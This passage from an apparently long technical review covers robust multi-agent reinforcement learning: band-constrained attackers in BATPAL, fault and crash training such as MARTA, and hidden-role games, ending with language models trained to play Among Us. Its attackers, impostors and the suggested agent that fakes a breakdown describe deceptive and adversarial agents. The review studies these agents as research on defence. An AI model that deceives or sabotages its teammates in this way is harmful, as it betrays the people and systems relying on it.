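The proof has two steps. First, no team can earn more than $V_{\max}$ against any adversary. Second, against the worst adversary in the band, the reference policy earns at least $V_{\max}$ minus a fraction $k/K$ of the full range, and $\pi^*_z$ earns at least as much as the reference policy.

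For mild adversaries, the bound rules out excessive caution. If the reference agent in the door task always pushes, the teammate that pushes 90% of the time has a severity of 0.1. This puts it in the first of four bands, where the bound is 0.25. The agent that always works alone has a regret of 0.6, which exceeds the bound.

The bound guarantees almost nothing against severe adversaries. In the top band, $k/K$ is 1 however many bands there are, so the permitted regret is the full range. Even the reference team, which has no defence, satisfies the bound in every band, so the result doesn't show that training makes a team more robust.

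It also assumes that the agents see the full state, that the optimisation is exact, and that the team has a separate policy for each victim and band. BATPAL trains one policy for all the types, and that policy has to infer which type it faces.

### Training attackers that stay in their bands

Kazari and Dán train one attacker network for each band, whichever agent is the victim. The attacker should do as much harm as possible to the team now in training, whose policy is $\pi$, without leaving its band against the reference team:

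$$\min_\rho V(\pi, \rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad l \leq V(\pi_0, \rho) \leq h$$

For band 2 of the example, $l = 60$ and $h = 80$. Without this constraint, all the attackers would pursue the same goal and might converge on similar behaviour.

Constrained reinforcement learning is common in work on safety, where a robot might have to reach a target without using too much power. One run of the robot shows both how far it got and how much power it used. Here the two quantities come from different teams, so no single episode can supply both. Kazari and Dán call this externally constrained reinforcement learning. Training proceeds as follows:

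1. MAPPO trains the reference team, which gives $V_{\max}$, and the researchers determine $V_{\min}$.
2. In each training round, the algorithm draws a victim and a band, or no adversary at all.
3. It runs one set of episodes with the current team. If there is an adversary, it runs a second set in which the same attacker controls the victim in the reference team.
4. It updates the belief network, the current team and the one attacker it drew.

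The attacker's update has to balance harm against the limits of its band. BATPAL does this with a log barrier, which replaces the constraint with two penalty terms:

$$\min_\rho \; V(\pi, \rho) - \lambda \log\big(V(\pi_0, \rho) - l\big) - \lambda \log\big(h - V(\pi_0, \rho)\big)$$

The penalties grow without limit as the reference team's return approaches either edge. Their combined push towards the middle of the band is proportional to

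$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{V(\pi_0,\rho) - l} - \frac{1}{h - V(\pi_0,\rho)}\right)$$

With the limits at 60 and 80, the term in brackets is 0 at a return of 70, about 0.95 at 61 and almost 10 at 60.1. The constant $\lambda$ was 0.1 in StarCraft and 0.2 in the other tasks.

The method is weak near the edges of the band, because the algorithm estimates the return from a limited number of episodes and a small error there changes the push enormously. Kazari and Dán therefore use MAPPO's clipped update for the part of the gradient that increases harm, so that one noisy estimate is less likely to move the attacker out of its band. If the estimated return is outside the band or very close to an edge, the attacker ignores the current team for that update and only moves back towards the middle.

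A version of BATPAL without clipping provably converges, with high probability, to a point where the gradient is nearly zero, though that point may be only a local solution. The proof requires the attacker to start inside its band and the step sizes to satisfy bounds that are hard to compute. It doesn't cover the clipped version that BATPAL uses.

The attackers may also lag behind the team. EIR-MAPPO updates its attackers more often than the team, but BATPAL updates at most one of its $K$ attackers each time it updates the team. BATPAL also uses the same learning rate for both sides.

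The loyal agents learn much as they do in EIR-MAPPO, except that the belief network estimates the probability of each victim and band. The whole procedure took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as training plain MAPPO and 10–19% longer than training EIR-MAPPO.

### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of BATPAL matter, Kazari and Dán changed them one at a time and tested the resulting teams against three attackers that none of them had trained with. The first attacker minimises the team's reward. The second, a stealthy attacker from their work with Shereen, receives

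$$-R_t + \sum_i \lambda_i \log \frac{p_i(a)}{\max_{a'} p_i(a')}$$

where $p_i(a)$ is the probability that teammate $i$ would have given to the victim's action $a$. The sum penalises surprising actions, and with every $\lambda_i$ at zero, this is the reward-minimising attacker again. The third attacker trained against a team that used the partial-control defence of Liu and colleagues. The table gives win rates for StarCraft and normalised rewards for Spread.

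| Version | 2s3z, minimises reward | 2s3z, stealthy | 2s3z, from partial control | Spread, minimises reward | Spread, stealthy | Spread, from partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BATPAL | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| No belief | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| True type instead of belief | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Attackers without clipping | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
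| Four fixed attackers | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Against the reward-minimising attacker on 2s3z, the team won 72% of its battles with the learned belief, 33% without it, and 34% when the researchers told it the true victim and band. The last figure is surprising because the correct information seems to have hardly helped. Knowing the attacker does help a team that has practised against it, and such a team won 75%.

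Kazari and Dán explain that the label gives an attack's severity but not what the attacker does. Each band has a single attacker network during training, so a team given the label "band 4" learns to respond to that particular attacker. An unfamiliar attacker in band 4 gets the same label even if it behaves quite differently, for example if it stays and blocks its allies whereas the training attacker deserts. A learned belief depends on what the teammate does. If the new attacker acts more like the training attacker from band 2, the belief can move towards band 2, which is wrong about the severity but may lead to a better response.

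Two other explanations are possible. A team that always receives the right label never practises under uncertainty, so it may not have learned a response that works reasonably well against several attackers. The team may also lack memory, because BATPAL's published settings, like EIR-MAPPO's, list a recurrent network only for the beliefs. Replacing or removing the belief may therefore have left the agents with no record of what their teammates had done.

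The label did help in one case, against the stealthy attacker in Spread, where it raised the score from 0.67 to 0.78. The learned belief did no better there than no belief. Perhaps this attacker was similar enough to the training attacker in its band for the learned response to work, but too subtle for the belief network to recognise.

The differences on 2s3z are too large to be explained by chance in the test battles. Each result covers 250 episodes, 50 per victim, so the standard error is about three percentage points. Variation between training runs could be much larger, and the results don't show it. In a separate test against the reward-minimising attacker, BATPAL won 16% of battles with three bands, 72% with four and 79% with five. EIR-MAPPO, which is roughly BATPAL with one band, won 35%. It is hard to see why three bands should be worse than one, or why a fourth should add 56 points,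 so some of these gaps may be due to luck in training. In Spread and on the StarCraft map MMM, the number of bands made little difference against this attacker.

Removing the clipping cut the win rate on 2s3z to about 40% against all three attackers. Kazari and Dán attribute this to attackers drifting so far outside their bands that they no longer represented those bands.

In the last version, four fixed attackers with different balances of harm and stealth replaced the bands. This team did worst of all against the stealthy attacker on 2s3z, winning only 14%, even though it had trained against similar attackers. Kazari and Dán conclude that a variety of attackers alone is not enough. But the fixed attackers also stopped learning, whereas BATPAL's attackers keep adapting to the team, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss came from removing the bands. A better test would keep the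 defenders' belief network and use a population of attackers that kept learning without bands.

### One victim, a uniform prior and one reference team

BATPAL normally assumes a single victim. To cover several, Kazari and Dán treat the victims as one compound agent with a single severity. The number of types then grows quickly, reaching 480 for three victims in a team of ten with four severity bands. A team they trained this way on MMM won 32% of battles when the reward-minimising attacker controlled two units and none when it controlled three.

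The prior is uniform over the types. If this means that every pair of victim and band is as likely as having no traitor, a team of five trains with everyone loyal in only one episode out of 21. If it means that the four bands and the loyal case are equally likely, everyone is loyal in one episode out of five. Either way, traitors are even more common than in EIR-MAPPO's training. A uniform prior also gives mild and severe adversaries equal weight, although an intruder who wants to do damage would choose to be severe.

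Correcting the prior after deployment is difficult because a traitor's past behaviour may not reveal what it could do. Suppose a traitor can block only one of two roads, the team doesn't know which, and the traitor has so far blocked neither. The team earns the same on both roads, so it can't learn which is safe. Whatever rule the team uses to choose a road, in at least one of the two cases it will take the vulnerable road at least half the time on average. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* proves more generally that if traitors may behave less harmfully than they could, no algorithm can guarantee from observed rewards and states alone that its policies will become secure against the worst attack. This is true even if the team knows which agent is the traitor.

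BATPAL covers unknown goals only indirectly. Its training attackers all minimise the current team's reward, and the bands limit how they do it. The idea is that an adversary with an unrelated goal does no more harm than the worst attacker in its band. This holds for an ideal policy that knows the band, but not necessarily for a neural network that has to estimate it. The tests don't show whether it holds in practice, because the test attackers also tried to lower the team's reward, sometimes while avoiding notice, and none had an unrelated goal such as filming the shelves.

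Finally, severity depends on the reference team. Suppose an adversary always passes objects clockwise. It wouldn't harm a reference team that also passes clockwise, but it could make one that passes the other way fail, so its severity might be anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on which habit the reference team learned. BATPAL could still discover a similar adversary, since the attacker in the first band looks for behaviour that harms the current team but not the reference team. But a teammate that occasionally slacks off may belong to the same band, and the team practises with only one attacker per band at a time.

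## Random failures and malicious teammates

BATPAL sorts bad teammates by how much harm they do, whether they are malicious or just broken, like a robot with a flat battery or a jammed wheel. In principle, a team that can withstand the worst possible teammate can also withstand a broken one, but teams rarely train against the worst possible attackers. For example, ROMANCE and WALL teams lost nearly all their battles on 2s3z when one unit did nothing.

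### What each kind of failure does

A member that drops out takes its share of the work with it. One that breaks down and stays where it is may also block its teammates, or may still be of some use. *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) gives the example of a robot whose wheels have failed: it is now an obstacle, but it can go on sending sensor readings. The paper separates the two effects by comparing the damaged team with a smaller team in which everyone works:

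$$FT = \%\Delta P_F - \%\Delta P_S$$

Here $\%\Delta P_F$ is the percentage change in performance when $m$ members have failed, and $\%\Delta P_S$ is the percentage change when the team starts with $m$ fewer members. Suppose five robots collect 100 items, four collect 84, and five with one stuck collect 70. Then $FT = -30 - (-16) = -14$. The team loses 16 items because the stuck robot isn't working and another 14 because it is in the way.

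Where a robot breaks down also matters. In *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), robots that got stuck in corridors blocked others, while failures outside the corridors reduced traffic and let the rest of the swarm work faster.

| Failure | Harm to the team | How teammates can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Loses its work | At once if the system reports it, otherwise perhaps never |
| Stuck | Loses its work and may block others | It stops moving, but so does a robot that is waiting |
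| Acting at random | Gets in the way and misleads others | A few odd actions usually give it away |
| Malicious | Any of these, at the worst moment | It can behave normally until it strikes |

Random behaviour is easy to recognise if teammates know what to expect. Suppose a working agent takes the expected action 90% of the time, and a broken one picks among five actions at random. The broken agent is eight times as likely to take an unexpected action, so three unexpected actions in a row raise the probability of a fault from 1% to 84%. A malicious agent can avoid leaving this evidence, but only by acting as expected, and so helping the team, in the meantime.

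### Training for missing and crashed members

Agents may need no special training for failures if they can see that a teammate has gone. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026) trained drones to collect data from sensors on the ground. Their method, F-MADDPG, adapts MADDPG to teams of any size up to a maximum. Its networks use attention, which learns how much weight to give each input, and a mask that leaves out absent drones. Each training episode starts with one to eight drones. Training uses small teams more often because a step with eight drones produces eight times as much experience as a step with one.

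In the tests, drones could fail permanently at any step, though the last one always survived. A policy trained without failures completed 99.6% of missions when no drones failed and 99.7% at the higher of two failure rates, taking about 31 seconds in both cases. Policies trained with failures did no better and took 33 to 37 seconds. A policy trained only with teams of five did much worse as failures became more frequent. When a team of five loses a drone, it becomes a team of four, which training has already covered if team sizes varied.

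This works because the drones share their positions and a failed one immediately disappears from the survivors' observations. Lamenza and colleagues trained each policy only once, so the differences in speed may be due to chance.

A breakdown can also change what the remaining agents have to do. *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2024) studies three hunters that chase a prey and must stay in communication range of one another. A plain MADDPG team completed 87.2% of its hunts, but only 38.2% when one hunter stopped working at the fifth step. In the paper's example, the other two approached the prey, then wandered in a corner while it escaped. In a harder version, one hunter carries valuable resources, and a teammate has to fetch them if it breaks down.

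The AACFT method marks a failed agent's data with a special value and uses attention to determine how much weight to give it. The critic learns to ignore the failed agent's observations and actions, which are no longer meaningful. The actors sometimes need to attend to the failed agent. For example, when the hunter with the resources failed, its rescuer's attention moved entirely to that hunter, then returned to the prey after the rescue. AACFT also gives more replay to the experiences its networks handle worst, many of which come from after a fault, when situations vary more.

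M3DDPG did about as well as AACFT when there were no faults, but it completed fewer tasks in every scenario with faults. Its agents had trained to handle slightly unhelpful teammates, which prepared them poorly for taking over a teammate's job or helping it. AACFT, however, depends on agents receiving a signal when a teammate has failed.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues removed that signal in *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022). In their simplest task, two agents have 20 steps to touch two buttons on a grid, and each sees only its own position. A team trained with QMIX learns to take one button each. If one agent freezes, the other touches the nearer button and then wanders aimlessly. An agent that has trained with crashes goes on to the second button. It doesn't have to detect the crash, and heading for the second button doesn't slow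 a working team, because the game ends before the agent gets there.

Their training method has a "coach" that sets the crash rate $\alpha$, the probability that each agent is out of action for the whole episode:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \rho\,\big(\mathbb{1}[e \geq \beta] - \alpha\big)$$

where $e$ is the team's latest performance, $\beta$ a threshold and $\rho$ a step size. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.01$, a good result raises the crash rate to 0.208 and a bad one lowers it to 0.198. The coach also discards draws in which more than a share $\alpha$ of the team has crashed.

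In StarCraft, crashed units acted at random. The table gives win rates when each unit had a 1% or 10% chance of crashing.

| Map | Own units | QMIX, 1% | Coach, 1% | QMIX, 10% | Coach, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 | 67.0 | 88.6 | 56.9 | 79.2 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s5z | 8 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 43.6 | 51.7 |
| 8m_vs_5z | 8 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 71.6 | 81.1 |
| 8s_vs_3s5z | 8 | 88.6 | 93.9 | 68.6 | 71.3 |

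The largest gain, 22 points on 3s_vs_5z, must come mostly from better ordinary play. With three units and a 1% crash rate, only 3% of battles contain a crash, so better handling of crashes can explain at most three of those points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that harder training gives a team a reason to look for better tactics when it would otherwise settle for a simple one that wins. The results on 8m_vs_5z are better evidence of tolerance to crashes, because the coach made no difference at a 1% crash rate but added almost ten points at 10%.

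The evidence for adjusting the crash rate is weaker. On 3s_vs_5z, agents trained at a fixed crash rate of 10% won 74.8% of games at the higher test rate. Agents trained with the coach won 79.2% with its best settings, but between 65% and 76% with the others.

### MARTA: faults where they matter most

The coach sets how often agents crash, but which agent crashes is random. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026) train an attacker to choose which agent fails and when. Their method, MARTA, adds two learners to an ordinary training algorithm such as QMIX. At each step, a Switcher either leaves the team alone or picks one agent to fail. If it picks one, an Adversary supplies that agent's action, which is either random or chosen to do as much harm as possible. The other agents act as usual and learn from the result.

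Each fault costs the Switcher a fixed amount $c$. If $g_t$ is its choice at step $t$, with 0 for no fault, the Switcher maximises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) + c\,\mathbb{1}[g_t \neq 0]\Big)\right]$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ holds the actions actually carried out. A fault is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the team's expected return by more than $c$. Take a car in a traffic simulation, with invented figures for the damage that the worst fault would do:

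| Situation | Damage | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 1$ | $c = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0.2 | Fault | No fault | No fault |
| Approaching a junction | 3 | Fault | Fault | No fault |
| Entering a busy junction | 8 | Fault | Fault | Fault |

When $c$ is near zero, the Switcher gains from causing a fault almost everywhere, so some agent is nearly always failing. Older adversarial methods also attack constantly, which tends to make a team overcautious. As $c$ rises, the Switcher causes faults only at critical moments, and the team works together normally for long stretches in between. If $c$ exceeds the damage of every possible fault, MARTA becomes ordinary training.

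In Traffic Junction, a grid where cars must cross without colliding, the trained Switcher concentrated its faults at intersections and at the points where cars enter and leave. Raising $c$ made faults rarer.

The right value of $c$ depends on the task's reward scale, and a designer may not know it in advance. A second version, MARTA-B, limits the number of faults during training and adds the number remaining to the state, much as ROMANCE does with its attack budget. A Switcher penalized for each fault will cause one whenever the damage is large enough, while a Switcher with a budget also has to save faults for better opportunities.

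MARTA's faults are also short, more like glitches than permanent breakdowns. Once a fault starts, it ends at each step with a fixed probability, which ranges from 0.5 to 0.95 in the published settings. It therefore lasts one or two steps on average, unless the Switcher picks the same agent again.

### What the proofs cover

Mguni and colleagues prove that the game between the team and the Switcher has a single value, which does not depend on which side commits to its policy first. Repeating the following update leads to that value from any starting point:

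$$V(s) \leftarrow \min\left\{\max_{\mathbf{a}}\Big[R(s,\mathbf{a}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big],\;\; c + \min_{i,\,a_i}\,\max_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} Q(s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})\right\}$$

The Switcher takes the smaller of the left-hand term, which is the value of continuing without a fault, and the right-hand term, which is the value after the worst fault plus the fault's cost. Q-learning that stores its estimates in a table converges to the solution with probability 1, and this result extends to the version with a budget.

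Learning also provably converges with linear approximation, where the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. It converges to an estimate whose error is at most $(1-\gamma^2)^{-1/2}$ times the smallest error those features allow, a factor of about seven when $\gamma = 0.99$.

Mguni and colleagues acknowledge that neither result covers deep networks, which their experiments use. In the right-hand term of the update, the working agents also choose their actions after learning which teammate has failed and what it is doing, information they don't have in deployment.

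### Gains over ordinary training

The experiments compared QMIX and VDN with and without MARTA while agents malfunctioned. In SimpleTag, a predator-prey game, several hunters pursue one target. The StarCraft maps come from a later version of the benchmark.

| Task | QMIX | With MARTA | Gain | VDN | With MARTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 | −48.2 | 11.1% | −40.1 | −24.9 | 37.8% |
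| SimpleTag | 395 | 480 | 21.4% | 347 | 420 | 21.2% |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.65 | 0.94 | 44.6% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 3.2% |
| StarCraft, 3m | 1.14 | 2.45 | 114.9% | 2.57 | 5.57 | 116.7% |
| StarCraft, 8m | 4.18 | 4.57 | 9.3% | 5.08 | 5.58 | 9.8% |

MARTA improved the average return in every row, but the percentages make some gains look larger than they are. On the usual StarCraft scale, a win is worth about 20, so a QMIX team that more than doubles its return from 1.14 to 2.45 still performs very badly. In foraging, plain VDN scored as well as QMIX with MARTA, even though VDN was tested at twice the fault rate, so a designer could have got the same improvement there by switching from QMIX to VDN.

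Mguni and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and reported the best checkpoint, which overstates the performance of methods whose scores fluctuate. The returns in the table are averages over each run's last five evaluations. With so few runs, QMIX's gains in foraging and on 8m are less than twice their standard error, so they could be due to chance. The gains in SimpleTag and on 3m are clearer.

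A separate experiment in SimpleTag tested whether the Switcher's choices matter. When a random trigger replaced the Switcher, the team did much worse. This makes sense if few moments are critical. For example, if a fault matters only when it hits one particular agent out of five at one particular step out of 50, a single randomly placed fault will matter in one episode out of 250. MADDPG with MARTA also did better than M3DDPG in SimpleTag.

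### When the faulty agent keeps changing

Mguni and colleagues also compared MARTA with EIR-MAPPO in Traffic Junction, foraging, SimpleTag and StarCraft. When one fixed agent malfunctioned with a constant probability at each step, the two methods did about equally well. When any agent could malfunction at any step, MARTA did better in all four environments.

A likely reason is that EIR-MAPPO assumes types stay fixed for the whole episode. Suppose a team has four agents and there is a 20% chance of a fault at each step. If the faulty agent is always the same, then after one observed fault we can expect that agent to fail in 20% of later steps and the others never to fail. If the faulty agent is instead drawn at random each time, each agent fails in 5% of steps, whatever it did before. An agent that still assumes fixed types will avoid the teammate it has just seen fail, even though that teammate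 is no more likely than anyone else to fail next and the rest of the team will cause three quarters of the later faults.

In the second case, past behaviour does not help predict who will fail next, so the best an agent can do is respond to the current situation. MARTA trains for this directly because its Switcher can choose a different agent at every step. The test therefore favoured MARTA. A fairer test would also train EIR-MAPPO with types that change during an episode.

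### Whether training for one covers the other

Training on random faults is a poor defence against deliberate ones. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, using four vehicles that merge into one lane while a fault distorts what one vehicle perceives of another. They trained the vehicles with random errors, froze their policies, and then trained an attacker to choose the errors within the same limits. The average reward of their most robust design fell from −0.14 to −5.72. Collisions hardly increased, because the attacker did much of its damage by slowing traffic. When the vehicles had trained against a learned attacker from the start, a new attacker did far less damage. These faults affect observations, but the result probably applies to faulty actions too, since random errors are seldom the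 most damaging combination.

Training against malicious teammates protects against random failures better than the reverse, though not completely. EIR-MAPPO, which trains only against malicious teammates, also coped with one that acted at random. In 2025 experiments, Li and colleagues found that robustness to random actions was more closely related to robustness to deliberately harmful actions than robustness to bad actions was to robustness to bad observations. However, this correlation across many trained teams does not show that training for one kind of action fault produces robustness to the other.

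Training against a worst-case teammate should prepare a team for a random breakdown when both call for the same response. In a StarCraft battle, the remaining units have to fight on without their teammate whether it has deserted or frozen. The training attacks also have to last as long as the breakdown. ROMANCE and WALL train teams against short bursts of attack, which may be why those teams coped so badly with a unit that was idle throughout.

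Preparing for a traitor is wasted effort when a traitor could make success impossible but real faults are mild. In the heavy-door task, for example, training with a teammate that never pushes does not help if the real teammate is only unreliable.

Worst-case training does not prepare agents for faults where they should help a teammate rather than distrust it. A team that has learned to avoid suspicious members will not collect the resources from a broken hunter or use the readings from a robot whose wheels have failed. A designer could add "broken" as a third type alongside "cooperative" and "adversarial", so that agents learn to help broken teammates and avoid adversarial ones. An adversarial agent might then fake a breakdown to draw its teammates away from the task.

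## Social deduction games and language-model teams

Social deduction games such as Avalon, Mafia (or Werewolf) and Among Us give agents many chances to bluff, while tasks like foraging offer few, such as faking a breakdown. In each game, a majority has to work together while a hidden minority works against it, and only the minority knows who is on which side. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden-Role Games*, note that a computer network with a few hijacked nodes has the same structure. The games also remove most other sources of difficulty. A loyal Avalon player mainly has to decide whom to trust, whereas a StarCraft team can also lose because it aims badly.

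### A failed mission in Avalon

In the five-player game, three players secretly belong to the Resistance and two are spies who know each other. One Resistance member, Merlin, also knows who the spies are. Before each mission, a player proposes a group of two or three, and everyone votes publicly. If a majority rejects the group, the next player proposes one, and five rejections in a row lose the game for the Resistance. The members of an approved group secretly choose success or failure. Resistance members must choose success, spies may choose either, and the mission fails if anyone chooses failure. Everyone learns how many players chose failure, but not which ones. Three failed missions win the game for the spies. After three successful missions, a spy called the Assassin guesses who Merlin is, and the Resistance wins only if the guess is wrong.

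Suppose player 1 is an ordinary Resistance member. Any two of the other four players could be the spies, which makes six equally likely pairs. Players 2 and 3 go on a mission, and one of them chooses failure. If each spy sabotages a mission 80% of the time, independently of the other, Bayes' rule gives:

| Spies | Before | Chance of exactly one failure | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 17% | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 | 9% |
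| 2 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 4, or 3 and 5 | 17% each | 0.8 | 23% each |
| 4 and 5 | 17% | 0 | 0% |

Player 1 now knows that at least one of players 2 and 3 is a spy. But the probability that player 2 is a spy has risen only from 50% to 55%, and the probability for player 4 has fallen only to 45%. If player 1 had gone on the mission with player 2, the same result would have proved that player 2 was a spy.

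### How many traitors a group can withstand

In Mafia, everyone votes by day to eliminate one player, and the mafia eliminates a citizen by night. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) proved in *Mafia* that citizens with no special roles can do no better than eliminate players at random. To do so, all players announce a random number at the same moment, and the sum determines who is eliminated. The result is random as long as at least one player chooses their number at random. More elaborate discussion can't help, because mafia members can talk and vote exactly as citizens would.

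With $R$ players, a mafia of about $0.643\sqrt{R}$ members won half of the simulated games. That is 6 members out of 100 players, but only 64 out of 10,000. The square root comes from a quantity that stays the same on average from one round to the next:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M'(M'-1)}{R'}\right] = \frac{M(M-1)}{R}$$

Here $M$ is the number of mafia members, and the primes mark the numbers after one more day and night. If 100 of 10,000 players belong to the mafia, the ratio is about 1. When only 100 players remain, a ratio of 1 means about ten mafia members, so their share has grown from 1% to 10%. The share grows because mafia members die only by day, while citizens also die at night.

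The theorem puts the chance that a mafia of $\eta\sqrt{R}$ members wins a large game between two bounds that depend only on $\eta$. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (Yao, 2008) objects that this does not establish the square-root rule, but its counterexample uses bounds that change with $R$, which the theorem doesn't allow. The paper also gives explicit bounds, which put the mafia's chance of winning between 4% and 11% when there are 10 mafia members among 10,000 players.

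If the citizens have a single detective, who learns each night whether one player belongs to the mafia, the mafia needs a fixed share of the group to have a comparable chance of winning, rather than a number that grows with the square root of the group's size. The detective helps most by identifying loyal citizens. A detective who hunted for mafia members would probably die after finding at most half of them, and the rest could still win. In Braverman and colleagues' strategy, the detective instead sends the confirmed citizens an encrypted list of one another's names and then asks to be voted out. The elimination reveals the detective's role, which proves that the list is genuine. The citizens on the list can then coordinate in secret, as the mafia does at night.

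*How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) gives the first provably optimal strategy for a game with a detective and one mafia member. The detective sends an anonymous message that hides a random ordering of the other players, and the group uncovers the ordering one name at a time to decide whom to eliminate. A lone mafia member can pose as a villager or as the detective, but not both, so either choice clears the other group. Brand's calculations suggest that with an odd number $n$ of players, the mafia's chance of winning approaches $1/n$. With 101 players, that is about 1%, compared with 12% when there is no detective. The optimal strategy against two or more mafia members is still unknown.

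### What the loyal side could achieve

Carminati and colleagues calculated the Resistance's exact chances of winning Avalon, which are shown in the table. They assumed that the Resistance plays as well as possible against spies who know its strategy, and that all players can exchange private messages.

| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 33% |
| Merlin | 67% | 75% |
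| Merlin, with one spy hidden from Merlin | 41% | 52% |
| Merlin, with two spies hidden from Merlin | 28% | 29% |

One informed loyal player more than doubles the Resistance's chances of winning. A Merlin who can't see either spy slightly lowers those chances, because the Assassin can still win by guessing who Merlin is. In all these versions, the Resistance would win every time if everyone knew the teams. Carminati and colleagues also proved that hiding the roles can reduce a team's chance of winning by at most a factor of $\binom{n}{k}$ for $k$ traitors among $n$ players, provided the traitors are a minority. For two traitors among five players, the factor is ten, because the team can always guess which two are the traitors and act accordingly, and it will be right at least one time in ten.

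Their analysis requires the loyal side to commit to its strategy first. If the traitors had to commit first, the loyal players could agree on a password that the traitors didn't know, and anyone who failed to say it would be exposed. A team that trains against a frozen traitor can learn a similar signal.

### DeepRole: planning and deduction together

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepRole, an Avalon program built around counterfactual regret minimisation, a method behind several strong poker programs. The method goes through the game many times. At each decision, it compares what each action would have earned with what the current strategy earned, and adds the difference to that action's running total, called its regret. On the next pass, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If three actions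 have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, it plays them 75%, 25% and 0% of the time.

In poker, players can see every bet, but in Avalon they can't see who sabotaged a mission. DeepRole therefore tracks what everyone can observe, such as the number of failure votes, and works out what each player must have done under each possible assignment of roles. There are 60 assignments, and DeepRole's belief in assignment $\rho$ after public history $h$ is

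$$b(\rho \mid h) \;\propto\; b(\rho)\,\big(1 - \mathbb{1}[h \text{ rules out } \rho]\big)\prod_i \pi_i\big(I_i(h, \rho)\big)$$

The product gives the probability that all the players would have acted as they did, given what each would know under $\rho$. The algorithm calculates each player's probability separately, so the product can be high even when $\rho$ is impossible. In the mission example, if players 4 and 5 were the spies, players 2 and 3 would both have chosen success with probability 1. The product alone would make players 4 and 5 the most likely pair of spies, even though that pair is impossible, so the middle factor sets its probability to zero.

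The full game is too large to search, so DeepRole looks ahead only to the next proposal. At that point, one of 45 neural networks uses the current belief to estimate the Resistance's chance of winning under each assignment. The researchers trained the networks backwards from the end of the game, using each one to produce training data for earlier stages. The version without the deduction step was the weakest they compared.

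DeepRole never trained on human games. On a popular Avalon website, it played with and against people who could chat with one another, but it neither sent nor read messages. The table shows the win rate of a fifth player who joins a group of four.

| Fifth player | Other four | All games | As Resistance | As spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | DeepRole | 46.9 | 34.4 | 65.6 |
| Human | DeepRole | 38.8 | 25.6 | 57.8 |
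| DeepRole | Humans | 60.0 | 51.4 | 67.4 |
| Human | Humans | 48.1 | 40.3 | 59.7 |

DeepRole did better than the average human in every comparison. Its results with four humans come from only 80 games, so its overall lead of 12 points is just over twice the standard error, and its leads in each role could be due to chance. The differences in groups with four DeepRole agents are much more certain. A Resistance team made up entirely of DeepRole agents won only 34% of its games, about half of the 67% that Carminati and colleagues calculated. Imperfect play may explain some of this gap, but much of it is probably due to the agents not communicating.

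### Hidden Agenda: watching what players do

Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) created *Hidden Agenda*, a game in which players judge one another mainly by how they move. Four crewmates carry fuel cells to the centre of a spaceship while one impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. A vote begins when another crewmate sees the impostor fire, or after 200 steps without a vote. The players can't talk, but they can change their votes over 25 steps while watching how the others vote. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of tests for multi-agent learning, includes the game.

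With ordinary actor-critic agents, the impostor ended up winning in all ten training runs. The researchers then gave the critic the hidden roles during training and taught each agent's memory network to predict them, much as EIR-MAPPO trains its belief network. With these additions, the crewmates came to win in five of ten runs, mainly by voting in three of them and mainly by finishing their tasks in the other two. The impostor still dominated the remaining five runs. Once one side started winning quickly, the other got too little useful experience to catch up.

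In the runs that crewmates won by finishing their tasks, they tended to move in pairs, which gave each crewmate a nearby witness, and to vote with their partners. In one game, the impostor fired at a crewmate and missed, but the others apparently couldn't tell which of the two had fired and voted out the crewmate. The impostor then attacked another crewmate, missed again, and lost the next vote. Each agent trained and played with the same four others, so these experiments don't show how a crew would handle an unfamiliar impostor.

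### Rewarding listening and useful speech

When language models play such games, a win or loss at the end reveals little about which messages helped. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues therefore trained listening and speaking separately in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In their simplified Among Us, four crewmates do tasks in a grid of rooms while an impostor tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, the survivors take turns speaking and then vote.

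Before the discussion and between messages, the game queries each crewmate on how it would vote. The listening loss is $-\log \pi(q \mid \tau)$, where $q$ is a vote for the real impostor and $\tau$ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard. The speaker's reward is the change in the sum of the probabilities that all living crewmates give to the real impostor. If three crewmates start at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and a message moves them to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the speaker earns 0.5.

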